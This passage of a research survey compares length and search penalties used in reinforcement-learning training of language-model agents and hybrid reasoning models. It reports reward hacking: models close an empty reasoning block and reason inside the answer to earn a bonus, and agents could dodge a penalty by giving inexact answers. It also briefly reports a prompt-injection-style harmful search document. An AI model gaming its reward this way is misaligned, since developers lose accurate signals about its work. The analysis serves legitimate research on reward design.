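Several projects from 2026 limit how many turns an agent takes, but not how much it may remember at each turn. Lamb and colleagues give the agent a budget for the whole task, in tokens, software calls or steps, and tell it at every turn how much is left. An empty step uses up part of a step budget, so the agent can't benefit from adding one as it could under a step-matched norm.

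Lamb and colleagues compared reward formulas by how far each one's success rate within the budget fell short of the best formula's, averaged over eight experiments. A formula that gives zero reward to any attempt over the budget fell short by 3.3 percentage points. A penalty that is zero up to the budget and then rises linearly did worst, falling short by 14 points. ABBEL's penalty and the step-matched version both have this shape. The poor result may not carry over to them, because Lamb and colleagues count a success as a failure if it goes even slightly over budget, whereas a belief state a few tokens above its norm does no harm. A curved penalty that also starts at the budget fell short by only 3.8 points, so the slope near the limit probably matters more than the absence of a penalty below it.

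*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent with at most five turns. Its reward for a right answer shrinks as it uses more turns, though never below a positive minimum. This would deter empty steps, but it penalizes useful searches just as much. *SearchArt* (2026) instead gives the same maximum efficiency reward to every trajectory length within a middle range, so an extra search within that range doesn't reduce the reward.

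How much such a plateau helps depends on where the developer sets it. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3.14 points when the target for tool costs dropped from 8 to 4, because the agent stopped checking its findings against other sources. With targets above 8, accuracy improved only slightly and the agent used noticeably more tokens.

### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

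The number of steps is only a rough guide to how much an agent needs to write. Another guide is the difficulty of the problem, which developers can estimate from how often the model solves it. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, have the model attempt each mathematics problem K times and compute the share p of right answers. In effect, the reward for each attempt is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × max(p, 1/K)

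The penalty per token is the full β on a problem the model always solves, and a quarter of β on one it solves a quarter of the time. The 1/K keeps a small penalty on problems it never solves.

Xiang and colleagues set β to one ten-millionth, so even a 10,000-token answer to the easiest problem loses only 0.001. Such a small penalty can work because they train with GRPO, which usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If they kept that step, the penalty has almost no influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers, but it has its full effect when every answer is right.

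The same thing happens when every answer is wrong. The factor 1/K is then the same for the whole group and cancels out, so the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage. The formula is meant to allow long reasoning on hard problems, but it would penalise length as strongly on the hardest problems as on the easiest. Adding the penalty after normalisation, as ABBEL does, would preserve the intended scaling, though β would have to be much larger.

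In tests with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, the penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length on MATH-500 from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students, the average length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The original model's AIME average was so close to the limit that many of its answers must have been cut off, so the accuracy comparison favors the shorter model.

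The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times for the original. The ratio was 4.57 for a rival model, whose training penalized correct answers of above-average length without adjusting for difficulty. The two models had different training data, but the result suggests that much of the adaptation does not depend on estimating difficulty. The trained model's answers became about half as long, while phrases such as "check" and "verify" became two-thirds rarer, so it cut its checking more than its other reasoning.

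The solve rate is a seriously flawed measure of difficulty for a search agent. If the agent remembers who the mayor of Paris is, it answers correctly on every attempt, so the problem counts as easy and gets the largest length penalty. The penalty therefore discourages searching most when the agent's memory is good enough to earn the reward. ABBEL's groups of two attempts would also give a very coarse estimate of the solve rate, and Xiang and colleagues advise using many more.

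### Comparing only right answers

Peng and colleagues combine the solve rate with a second safeguard. Peng and colleagues measure how far each right answer is from the average length of the right answers, in standard deviations, and convert that distance z into a length score between 0 and 1:

length score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

An answer of average length scores 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.73. Its advantage is then

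advantage = accuracy advantage − β × p × (length score − average length score of the other right answers)

The length term applies only to right answers. It is always smaller than β, which Peng and colleagues set to at most 0.5, and the accuracy advantages of right and wrong answers differ by more than 1, so a right answer can never rank below a wrong one. ABBEL's penalty does not guarantee this, as trajectory A shows.

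On four mathematics tests, a small model trained this way averaged 68.5% with 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens after training without a length penalty. Peng and colleagues also removed each safeguard in turn. Without the factor p, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, no better than the model's score before this training. When they kept p but compared the lengths of all answers in the group, right or wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, but the average answer grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens. Scaling by difficulty seems to protect accuracy on hard problems, and comparing only right answers accounts for more of the reduction in length.

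The evidence for the first effect is weak, since the AIME has 30 problems and 4.6 points is fewer than two of them. On a second model, the full method lowered the AIME score from 31.1% to 29.8% and cut the number of tokens by a quarter.

Restricting a length reward to right answers protects better in some designs than in others. *HMPO* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies correctness by a length term, so a right answer that exceeds an adaptive budget earns zero, the same as a bad guess, even if the work was thorough.

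The next table applies these ideas to the longest belief states of trajectories A and B. The second row multiplies ABBEL's penalty by the share of correct answers in the pair. The third row uses Peng and colleagues' formula with β = 0.2.

| Penalty | A right, B wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 400 tokens | A −2, B −1 | A −3, B 0 |
| Fixed threshold, scaled by solve rate | A −0.5, B −1 | A −3, B 0 |
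| Right answers only | A +1, B −1 | A −0.09, B +0.09 |
| Step-matched | A +1, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

Scaling the penalty by solve rate helps A when B is wrong but not when both are right. Comparing lengths only among right answers removes any reward for a wrong guess but still slightly favors the remembered answer. That preference is small in each group but always in the same direction, and with two right answers it would be the same if A were longer by one token instead of 550. Only the step-matched penalty treats the two right answers equally, and only as long as nobody exploits the norm.

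### Charging the step that caused the excess

ABBEL penalizes a whole trajectory even when a single belief state is responsible. Yi and colleagues penalize individual edits instead. They train a small model, the manager, to edit the context of a separate search agent, whose weights stay fixed. After each of the agent's steps, the manager can rewrite, merge or delete messages. If the edited context exceeds the length limit, only that edit receives the penalty of −0.8.

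The program normalises these step-level rewards across all the steps in a group, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to the advantage for the final answer. Even with this small weight, a rare overrun can count as much as a wrong answer, but only at the step where it happened. If a group had 100 steps and only one earned a penalty, normalising would turn the −0.8 into about −10, and the weight would bring it to −1.

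The manager does not choose the searches, so it cannot lower its penalty by searching less. It could still mislead the agent into stopping early, but on BrowseComp-Plus, three of the four agents gave up early less often with their trained managers than without them. Average accuracy across the four agents rose from 24.2% to 33.6%.

The token penalty's contribution is unknown because Yi and colleagues removed all the step-level rewards together, including bonuses for finding important documents. Without these rewards, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 33.3% for one agent and from 26.2% to 24.4% for another. Overruns were probably rare by the end of training, since the manager could read about 32,000 tokens and the edited contexts averaged between 1,900 and 7,000.

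Those averages suggest that a step-matched norm would have to allow for differences between agents. The manager trained for DeepSeek-V3 condensed the context at almost every step and kept it short. The one trained for GLM-4.5-Air let search results accumulate and then cleared many of them at once. GLM-4.5-Air gained little from managers trained for other agents, because they deleted details that it could have used. A norm taken from DeepSeek-V3 would have penalised GLM-4.5-Air's manager for keeping those details.

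A single model such as ABBEL could use the same idea by applying the penalty only to the belief call that exceeded the limit. If A and B were both right, A's five search decisions would keep an advantage of zero, and only the call that wrote the 700-token belief state would receive −3. This would avoid penalizing searches directly, without needing a norm. But the limit on the belief state would still be fixed, so after many searches the agent might have to drop facts to stay within it.

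*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) goes further and divides a length penalty according to how useful each part of the reasoning was. Its method cuts the reasoning into pieces of roughly equal length, measures how much each piece raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and assigns more of the penalty to pieces that contribute little. Applying this test to searches would bring back the original bias. If the model can already produce the mayor's name without searching, a search that confirms it hardly changes the probability of the correct answer, so the search would be treated as waste.

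### Counting findings instead of steps

The agent's findings would be a better basis for an allowance than its steps. In the sixteen-question task, a program could check how many of the stored answers appear in the belief state and allow a certain number of tokens for each. An empty step would then add nothing to the allowance. But many of the questions need an intermediate fact, such as the name of a film's director before the director's birthplace, and the agent would have to carry that fact without an allowance. An answer the agent remembered would also add as much to the allowance as one it had looked up.

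Counting relevant documents would separate the two. BrowseComp-Plus marks which documents matter for each question, and Yi and colleagues use these marks in training. When a search returns one of the most important documents, the manager's preceding edit receives a reward of 0.6, or 0.3 for a document of the next rank. A developer could use the same marks to set a length norm, allowing a fixed number of tokens for each relevant document found so far. Neither repeating a search nor answering from memory would raise the norm, though an agent that answers from memory has little to write down anyway. Most tasks lack such marks, so the developer would need another model to judge relevance. An agent under pressure to increase its allowance would then have a reason to collect documents that the model would wrongly judge relevant.

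## Penalties on searching and the return to remembered facts

ABBEL's penalty discourages searching only indirectly, through the notes that each search leaves behind, and nobody has published a count of its searches. In other projects, developers penalize the searches themselves and report how many the agents still make. Under these penalties, agents do fall back on memory, often on questions where their memory is wrong. Some of the searches they drop were unnecessary, though, so a lower count can also mean that the agent has become more efficient.

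### Free searches and searches at a fixed price

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for searching. The agent initially answered some questions without searching, but by round 50 of training it almost never did. Later, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence to answer. An extra search sometimes turns a wrong answer into a correct one and is never penalized, so this reward does not discourage unnecessary searches.

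Tang and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for searches. The number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed at about round 250. They think the agent had learned to skip searches it needed. They do not report the size of the penalty, and a smaller one might have done less damage.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, tested a similar charge at several sizes:

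reward = 1 − λ × number of searches if the answer is right, otherwise 0

The agent could search at most three times per question. With λ at 0.05, a right answer therefore earns at least 0.85, so the agent should never give up a right answer to save a search. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's results on seven sets of questions. The last column is the accuracy of the answers it gave without searching.

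| Charge per search (λ) | Right answers | Searches per question | Right when it did not search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 1.64 | Almost always searched |
| 0.05 | 33.2% | 0.77 | 36.1% |
| 0.10 | 33.0% | 0.74 | 35.7% |
| 0.25 | 32.1% | 0.67 | 35.9% |

When the penalised agent answered from memory, it was wrong almost two times out of three. An agent that could accurately judge the reliability of its recall would answer from memory mainly when the recalled fact was right.

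Making the search penalty λ five times larger changed little, probably because GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of λ whenever every attempt at a question is right. A small penalty therefore puts as much pressure on easy questions as a large one.

If every attempt at a hard question fails, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from that question, including whether it should have searched. Such questions therefore do nothing to offset the penalty on searching. Lin and colleagues also tested their agents on questions with no known answer, where an agent should at least search before it replies. The agent trained without the penalty searched 98.5% of the time, and the penalised agent 43.3%.

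A small reward for searching, given even when the answer is wrong, may be enough to prevent this. Lin and colleagues also trained an agent with IKEA, an earlier method that gives right answers a bonus of up to 0.2, which shrinks by about 0.07 with each search. That is slightly more than the penalty per search in the first penalised run. But IKEA also gives a wrong answer 0.05 if the agent searched. This agent averaged only 0.88 searches per question, yet it searched on 97% of the unanswerable ones. When every attempt fails, the 0.05 is the main difference between the attempts' rewards, so normalisation scales it up to full strength. IKEA also penalises formatting errors, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the 0.05.

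Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, compared several rewards for an agent that answers questions about images and can search by text or by image. One version reduced the reward for a right answer by 10% if the agent had used any tool. Another paid a bonus for every attempt that used a tool, and a third paid it only when the agent's decision matched a label that said whether the question needed one. These are averages over five tests:

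| Reward | Right answers | Questions on which the agent used a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 52.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% less for using a tool | 47.7% | 81.9% |
| Bonus for using any tool | 48.8% | 99.6% |
| Bonus for matching the label | 52.8% | 88.8% |

All four rewards also include a small bonus for correct formatting. Yan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the agent "tool-shy", and it used tools less than the agent with labels on all five tests. But skipped searches are unlikely to explain all of the lost accuracy. The penalised agent skipped tools on 7% more of the questions than the agent with labels, and it was 5 points less accurate. For skipping alone to cause that gap, about three quarters of those extra questions would have to change from right to wrong, but the agent with labels gets only about half of all questions right. Some of the gap may be due to the training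 settings. When Yan and colleagues gave the label bonus more weight, the agent used tools about as often as before, but its accuracy fell to 49.5%.

### When remembering is a saving

To find out which searches an agent needs, Tang and colleagues had it attempt questions with search disabled. It could answer 12.7% of them from parametric knowledge at round 100 of training and 24.3% at round 300. If the developer cares only about correct answers, an agent that stops searching on those questions has eliminated unnecessary work.

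The score could have risen without the model's weights gaining new facts. Lin and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model without any search, and its score rose from 19.1% to 23.1%. Training may have made it better at recalling what it already knew, or at phrasing answers the way the exact-match test requires.

Any fixed rule about searching therefore goes out of date as the agent trains. At round 300, a flat penalty still applies to searches on the three quarters of questions that the agent cannot answer without searching. A list of answerable questions drawn up before training has the opposite fault, because it omits those the agent has since learned to answer from memory.

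Fewer searches can also make an agent safer. Lin and colleagues placed a harmful document at the top of the first search result. An agent that could search freely searched on 97% of the questions, and the attack succeeded in 91.7% of cases. An agent they had trained to search only when necessary searched on 80% of the questions, and the attack succeeded in 76.7% of cases.

Both Tang et al. and Lin et al. have their agents search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the text experiments cannot show what happens when remembered facts become outdated. A developer who needs current answers would have to count fewer of these dropped searches as savings.

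### Charging only for surplus searches

In SAAS, Tang and colleagues replace the flat charge with one that depends on the question. The agent attempts each question eight times, four times with search disabled and four times with search enabled. A program then sorts the question into one of three classes:

- **No search needed:** at least two of the four attempts without search are right.
- **Search needed:** no attempt without search is right, but at least one with search is.
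- **Undetermined:** everything else, such as a question with exactly one right answer from memory.

The reward for an attempt is its F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the answer and the stored one and runs from 0 to 1. If the answer matches completely, the program also subtracts a charge:

- no search needed: 0.05 × number of searches
- search needed: 0.05 × (number of searches − fewest searches in any right attempt)
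- undetermined: nothing

Suppose a question needs a search, and three attempts answer it correctly after two, three and five searches. The minimum sufficient search count is two, so the rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0.85. A wrong answer that has no overlap with the correct answer gets 0, no matter how few searches the agent made.

Tang and colleagues first train for correct answers alone, and add the penalty on searching only when accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving. In one run, the average number of searches then fell from about 2 to below 1, while the F1 score dipped slightly and recovered. The late start seems to matter a great deal. A 3-billion-parameter model penalized from the beginning made 0.95 searches per question and got 40.9% right, compared with 1.13 searches and 45.8% for the full method.

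The distinction between the first two classes probably matters less than it appears to. Suppose four correct attempts make one, one, two and three searches. If the question needs no search, they receive rewards of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. If it does need one, each reward is 0.05 higher, which leaves the advantages unchanged. An agent that always searches at least once would therefore not learn from this penalty that it could have answered from memory. Training can reinforce answering without a search only after the agent has tried it.

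Four attempts are also a small sample. An agent that remembers the right answer 30% of the time will get at least two of four right in 35% of cases, and the program will then class a question the agent usually gets wrong without searching as needing no search. The minimum sufficient count also depends on luck, because one correct guess without searching lowers it to zero, and the penalty then applies to every search in the other correct attempts.

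The penalty applies only when the answer matches completely, so an agent can avoid it by giving an inexact answer. Suppose an agent makes four searches on a question that needs none and gives the correct three-word answer, for a reward of 0.80. If it adds an unnecessary word, its F1 score falls to 0.86, but the penalty no longer applies, so it gets a higher reward for a worse answer. Tang and colleagues report no agent doing this.

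The next table compares SAAS with training for correctness alone and with HiPRAG, a method that rewards individual search steps for their usefulness. Tang and colleagues ran all the tests, on the same seven question sets that Lin and colleagues used, but a language model judged the answers.

| Model | Training | Right answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 46.5% | 2.26 |
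| Qwen2.5-3B | HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 53.6% | 2.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | SAAS | 52.8% | 1.25 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPRAG was 1.1 points more accurate than SAAS but made more than twice as many searches. It searched on every question the model could have answered from memory, while SAAS searched on 45.9% of them.

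Compared with training for correctness alone, SAAS loses about a point of accuracy on average, but the loss varies by dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the larger Qwen2.5 model went from 2.26 searches per question to 0.56 with no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from several pages, it went from 3.02 searches to 0.96, and its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. One search returns three documents and can sometimes supply all the evidence, but since the agent averaged fewer than one search per question, it must have answered some HotpotQA questions entirely from memory. The agent seems to have dropped only unnecessary searches on TriviaQA, but some necessary ones as well on HotpotQA.

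Small differences between these runs may not mean much. Tang and colleagues also varied how many right answers from memory put a question in the first class. Raising the number from two to four exempts more questions from the penalty, which should bring accuracy closer to the 46.5% of the agent that searched without penalty. Instead, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.0%, with about as many searches. Unless penalizing fewer questions does some unexplained harm, separate runs seem to differ by two or three points by chance. A variant that classified the questions once, before training, got 42.8%, so the case for updating the classes during training is weaker than the gap between 42.8% and 45.8% suggests.

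How to count a wasted search is debatable. For their final comparison, Tang and colleagues call a search redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the documents it retrieves. By this measure, SAAS cuts redundant searches on the 7-billion-parameter model from 15.4% to 6.3%. The earlier figure of about half counts searches made after the agent has enough evidence. The final comparison's measure counts every successful check of a correct memory as waste, even though the agent may not have known the memory was correct until it checked.

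Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also charge only for searches above the fewest that have sufficed, and only when the answer is right. With n as that minimum and m as the number of searches, a fully correct answer earns

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.75 × max(0, m − n))

One surplus search lowers the reward from 1 to 0.74, and a second lowers it to 0.61. The penalty carries over n, the fewest searches that have produced a correct answer to a question, from earlier rounds of training. A single lucky guess without a search would therefore set n to zero for that question until training ended. SAAS instead recalculates n from the current attempts.

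Lan and colleagues combine the search penalty with written advice. Every five rounds, a language model compares good and bad attempts and writes guidelines. They add these guidelines and an example of a successful attempt to the agent's prompt during training. Across four sets of questions, the trained agent made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an agent trained without a search penalty, at similar accuracy.

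The advice and examples seem to protect accuracy when searches are penalized. On HotpotQA, an agent with no penalty, advice or examples made 2.16 searches per question and had an F1 score of 51.3. With only the adaptive penalty, it made 1.03 searches and scored 49.3. With the advice and examples but no penalty, it made 2.06 searches and scored 54.5, and adding the penalty reduced these to 1.62 and 54.1. The penalty therefore lowered F1 by 2 points without the advice and examples and by 0.4 with them, though it also removed fewer searches in the second case.

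Even the complete method may search too little on the hardest questions. On MuSiQue, where it was least accurate, the agent averaged 1.26 searches on questions it got wrong and 1.34 on those it got right. On the other three datasets, it searched more on questions it got wrong, as expected if it kept looking for missing evidence. Lan and colleagues suggest that the agent ends its attempts early on MuSiQue because the questions are difficult.

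### Training the decision separately

A developer can reduce searching without penalizing it. In AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues first train one model to answer questions both with and without search, rewarding only correctness. They then sample several answers from memory to each training question. If at least half are right, the correct decision for that question is to answer from memory; otherwise, it is to search. In a second stage, they reward the model for reasoning to the correct decision. In use, the model decides whether to search before it starts to answer.

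This reward penalizes searching too much and too little equally, so the agent has no incentive to avoid searching as such. The 3-billion-parameter model made 1.08 searches per question and got 36.0% right, which is 2.8 percentage points higher than with a search penalty of 0.05 and 2.1 points lower than with no search penalty.

The developer can also set how reliable memory has to be. When Lin and colleagues required nine right answers out of ten instead of half, searches rose to 1.21 per question and accuracy to 36.8%. The answers the agent gave without searching were right 55.9% of the time, up from 45.1%. A high requirement suits a developer who prefers an unnecessary search to a confident mistake.

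Yan and colleagues use a much looser standard for their labels. They have the original model attempt each question eight times without tools, and they label the question as not needing a tool if any of the answers is right. A model that remembers an answer one time in ten would pass that test 57% of the time. They also examined 200 questions labelled as needing a tool and found that 78.5% did require outside knowledge. They did not report a similar check of the questions labelled as answerable from memory, where a wrong label would teach the agent to guess.

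### Agents that stop asking when questions are free

Agents can also lose the habit of seeking information when nothing discourages it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained models to diagnose patients, work out a user's preferences and solve technical problems, mostly by questioning a simulated person. The reward depended on the final result, with no penalty for length or for asking questions. Rewards often rose during training, but the questions became no more informative and sometimes became less so.

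In the medical task, Zou and colleagues replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained model's score from 41.25% to 30.5%, and the trained model's from 61% to 55.5%. The trained model therefore scored higher without real replies than the untrained model did with them. It had learned to rely more on the initial case description and less on the conversation. It also stuck more closely to its first judgement.

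Zou and colleagues attribute this to the way two skills depend on each other, asking useful questions and revising beliefs in light of the answers. When an agent revises badly, a good question does not improve the result, so training does not reinforce asking it. Poor questions, in turn, give the agent little information from which to learn to revise. To test the effect of poor revision, they kept the agent's questions fixed and had a stronger system do the revising. The link between informative questions and high reward became much stronger.

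They also derive a limit on how fast each skill can improve when both are weak. Write Q for how much the replies would raise an ideal reasoner's confidence in the truth, and B for how far the agent's own confidence moves towards the truth. For a training update of small size η, approximately,

improvement in Q ≤ η × α × B

improvement in B ≤ η × (β × Q + γ × B)

where α, β and γ are constants that depend on the task. If B is close to zero, Q can hardly improve, and if both are close to zero, neither can. Zou and colleagues call this state information self-locking. The result depends on several assumptions about how belief and reward are connected, but it shows how an agent could stay stuck without any penalty.

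Zou and colleagues' remedy moves some of the advantage within each attempt from uninformative questions to informative ones, and one version also moves it from bad revisions of belief to good ones. The remedy improved the final score in 27 of 28 comparisons, and in one preference task it raised the score from 18% to 80%. Some of that gain may not come from the information in the marks, because the score in that task was still 30% when they made the marks random by flipping each one with probability one half.

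By contrast, search agents trained only for correctness in the studies by Tang, Lin and Yan ended up searching on nearly every question. This may be because search results are easier for an agent to use than a patient's replies. A search often returns a passage that contains the answer, so even a weak agent benefits and training reinforces searching. A patient's reply about one medicine rules out a few diagnoses at most, and it helps only when the agent combines it with other replies.

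A shortage of memory can also reduce searching, even when the reward favours searching. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained an agent for long research tasks and gave it a small bonus for each tool call, up to thirty calls, whenever its answer earned some reward. With a context limit of about 128,000 tokens, the agent's tool use grew and then levelled off. With half that limit, many attempts ran out of context, and tool use later fell sharply. The agent gave a valid answer in 67% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the larger limit, and its accuracy on one benchmark was 22.8% rather than 59.8%.

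The average number of tool calls rose from 29.5 to 54.9 when the software kept only the five most recent tool results in full, alongside the agent's own reasoning. Even so, the context at the end of an attempt shrank from about 51,000 tokens to 19,000. These experiments come closest to measuring the link that Lidayan and colleagues suspected in ABBEL, that searching less keeps the agent's memory short. However, an agent that hits the hard limit in these experiments may lose its whole answer, while ABBEL's penalty only lowers the advantage.

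When search agents stop searching under a penalty on searches, the penalty is a likely cause, because comparable agents without it search almost constantly. ABBEL's question-answering task is similar enough to those experiments that suppressed searching is plausible there too. Blaming a length penalty is riskier in a task like ABBEL's programming exercise, where the agent questions a simulated user. The agent might stop asking useful questions even when rewarded only for success, in which case removing the penalty would not bring the questions back.

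## Reasoning that moves into the answer

A language model can move work to where it isn't counted, instead of dropping it as an agent does when it skips a search. This has happened with hybrid models, which can either reason in a marked block before the answer or answer directly. Some developers reward these models for leaving the block empty, and the models learn to reason in the answer instead.

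### Direct answers that contain reasoning

The reasoning block lies between an opening and a closing marker. When a user switches reasoning off in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of hybrid models, the software inserts an empty block before the model starts writing. The same weights produce answers with and without a reasoning block, so the empty block is only a cue, and the model can still reason in the text that follows.

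*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME problems. The model got 63% right with reasoning on, using 11,395 tokens per answer, and 24% right with reasoning off, using 4,062. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode, got 7% right using 1,729 tokens. Even with reasoning off, Qwen3 wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm", which Qwen2.5 never did. A language model used as a judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with reasoning off, depending on the model and the test.

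Wang and colleagues also trained three versions of one base model, each on 80,000 mathematics examples. The version trained only on direct answers got 53% of MATH-500 right, using 430 tokens per answer. The version trained on a mixture of direct and reasoned answers got 77% right in direct mode, but it used 2,971 tokens per answer and wrote words like "wait" tens of thousands of times over the whole test. Reasoning therefore spread into the direct answers without any reward for hiding it, and this extra reasoning probably accounts for much of the higher accuracy.

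Reasoning in a direct answer is not always evasion. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) counts an answer as containing inference if it shows at least one step of deduction or calculation. With reasoning switched off, the tested models showed inference in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% to open-ended mathematics problems. When told to give only the final answer, they still showed inference in 62% of the open-ended answers, and their average accuracy on those problems fell by about 15 percentage points.

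An ordinary worked solution would count as inference by this standard. To show that a reward has moved reasoning into the answer, researchers therefore need evidence that the amount of reasoning in the answer grew during training, or that the answer contains the false starts and rechecking that normally appear in the reasoning block.

### A bonus for an empty block

Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied a reward that pays more for direct answers. It comes from an earlier method called AutoThink:

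| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the reasoning block | 1 | 0 |
| Model leaves the block empty | 2 | −1 |

The reward works like a crude length penalty, because a right answer loses a point if the reasoning block contains anything. It is meant to make the model answer directly when it can do so reliably and reason when it cannot. But the program that assigns the reward checks only whether the model closes the block immediately, so reasoning in the rest of the output is not penalized.

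Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time with reasoning and 60% of the time without. Reasoning in the block earns an average of 0.9, and answering without reasoning earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the reward correctly favours the block. If the model closes the block and then reasons in the answer, it is still right 90% of the time but earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. In general, if p is the chance of success with reasoning, reasoning in the block earns p and reasoning in the answer earns 3p − 1. Moving the reasoning into the answer therefore earns more whenever p is above one half.

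Gan and colleagues found this behaviour in a model that AutoThink's developers released after the first stage of its training. On the 2024 AIME, its supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 when it reasoned in the block. In one of these answers, the model closed the block immediately, worked through the problem with phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and later wrote the closing marker again.

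To see how the behaviour develops, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward and searched its direct answers for such words. The share of direct answers containing them rose from 3.9% at round 100 of training to 17.9% at round 300 and 94.2% at round 500. The direct answers also became much longer. Both changes suggest that the model had learned to do its reasoning in the answer, and the low starting figure rules out that it had always done so.

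### A cap for each question

One remedy is to cap the length of direct answers, and AdaptThink, another earlier method, uses the same cap for all of them. Gan and colleagues argue that no single cap can suit every question. For example, the model might be able to reason in 300 tokens about an easy question that needs a 50-token solution, while a hard question needs a 900-token solution. A 900-token cap lets the model put all its reasoning about the easy question into the answer. A 200-token cap penalises that answer, but it also penalises every complete solution to the hard question.

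Their method, Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT), sets the cap separately for each question. In a GRPO group, some of the attempts usually use the block. After the block, a reasoning model normally writes a clean solution without false starts, which is roughly what a direct answer should look like. TNT measures these solutions and sets

cap = 2 × average length of the solutions that follow a reasoning block

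If no attempt at the question used the block, the cap is 1,000 tokens. The reward for a direct answer is then

- 2 if it is right and within the cap
- −1 if it is wrong and within the cap
- −2 if it exceeds the cap, whether right or wrong

Answers that use the block still earn 1 or 0. In one example, the original model reasoned for 1,342 tokens about a continued fraction and then wrote a 479-token solution. Based on that attempt alone, the cap would be 958 tokens. The trained model answered directly in 579 tokens, which would have passed, but an answer that also included the 1,342 tokens of reasoning would have scored −2.

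The factor of two keeps TNT from penalizing solutions slightly longer than average, but it also leaves room for some reasoning, up to about the length of the solution. The model has little incentive to raise the limit by padding the solutions it writes after the block. A longer solution raises the limit for the other attempts at the same question, and because GRPO compares attempts with one another, raising their limit can only lower an attempt's own advantage.

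With the cap, 7.2% of direct answers contained words such as "wait" at round 300, and 5.1% did at round 500. The next table compares the finished model with models from earlier methods, all built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Thinkless first trains the model to imitate a very large set of example answers in both modes. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests, except that Thinkless gave no direct answers on two of them.

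| Method | Right answers | Tokens per answer | Tokens per direct answer | Tokens per answer with reasoning block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.0% | 12,736 | None given | 12,736 |
| AutoThink, first stage | 34.5% | 8,140 | 5,876 | 9,712 |
| AutoThink, final stage | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,570 | 7,413 |
| AdaptThink, default setting | 36.1% | 5,104 | 2,281 | 9,104 |
| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 402 | 8,761 |
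| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 837 | 6,736 |

TNT has the highest accuracy and uses less than half as many tokens as the original model. Most of that saving does not come from direct answers. The model answered directly on only 1.7% of attempts at the 2024 AIME and on 29.4% at AMC23, its highest rate on any test. Even if those answers had used no tokens, they would explain only about a fifth of the saving, unless the model answered directly on the problems that usually take it longest.

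The rest comes from shorter reasoning in the block, although the reward has no length term for answers that use the block. But training limited each output to about 16,000 tokens, and the original model averaged more than that on AIME problems. The limit may have shortened the reasoning the same way ThinkPrune's hard limit did.

The experiments show that a cap prevents most of the evasion, but they are weaker evidence that the cap has to vary by question. Gan and colleagues compared TNT with a version that had no cap, not with one that had the same cap for every question. AdaptThink does use a single cap, and its direct answers contain more reasoning words than TNT's, but the two methods differ in other ways. Gan and colleagues print two worked examples, one easy and one hard. The original model's solutions take 479 and 671 tokens, and its reasoning takes 1,342 and 11,156. A single cap of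 1,000 tokens would have left enough room for either solution but not for the reasoning. The argument for separate caps depends on how many training questions are so easy that the reasoning about them is shorter than a hard problem's solution.

### New ability or reused reasoning

Reasoning can also move into direct answers when the reward gives no bonus for an empty reasoning block. Developers often train hybrid models in direct mode to make their quick answers more accurate. Accuracy may improve because the model gets better at answering directly, or because it starts using its existing reasoning mode outside the reasoning block. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) call the second possibility thinking leakage and estimate how much it contributes to the improvement.

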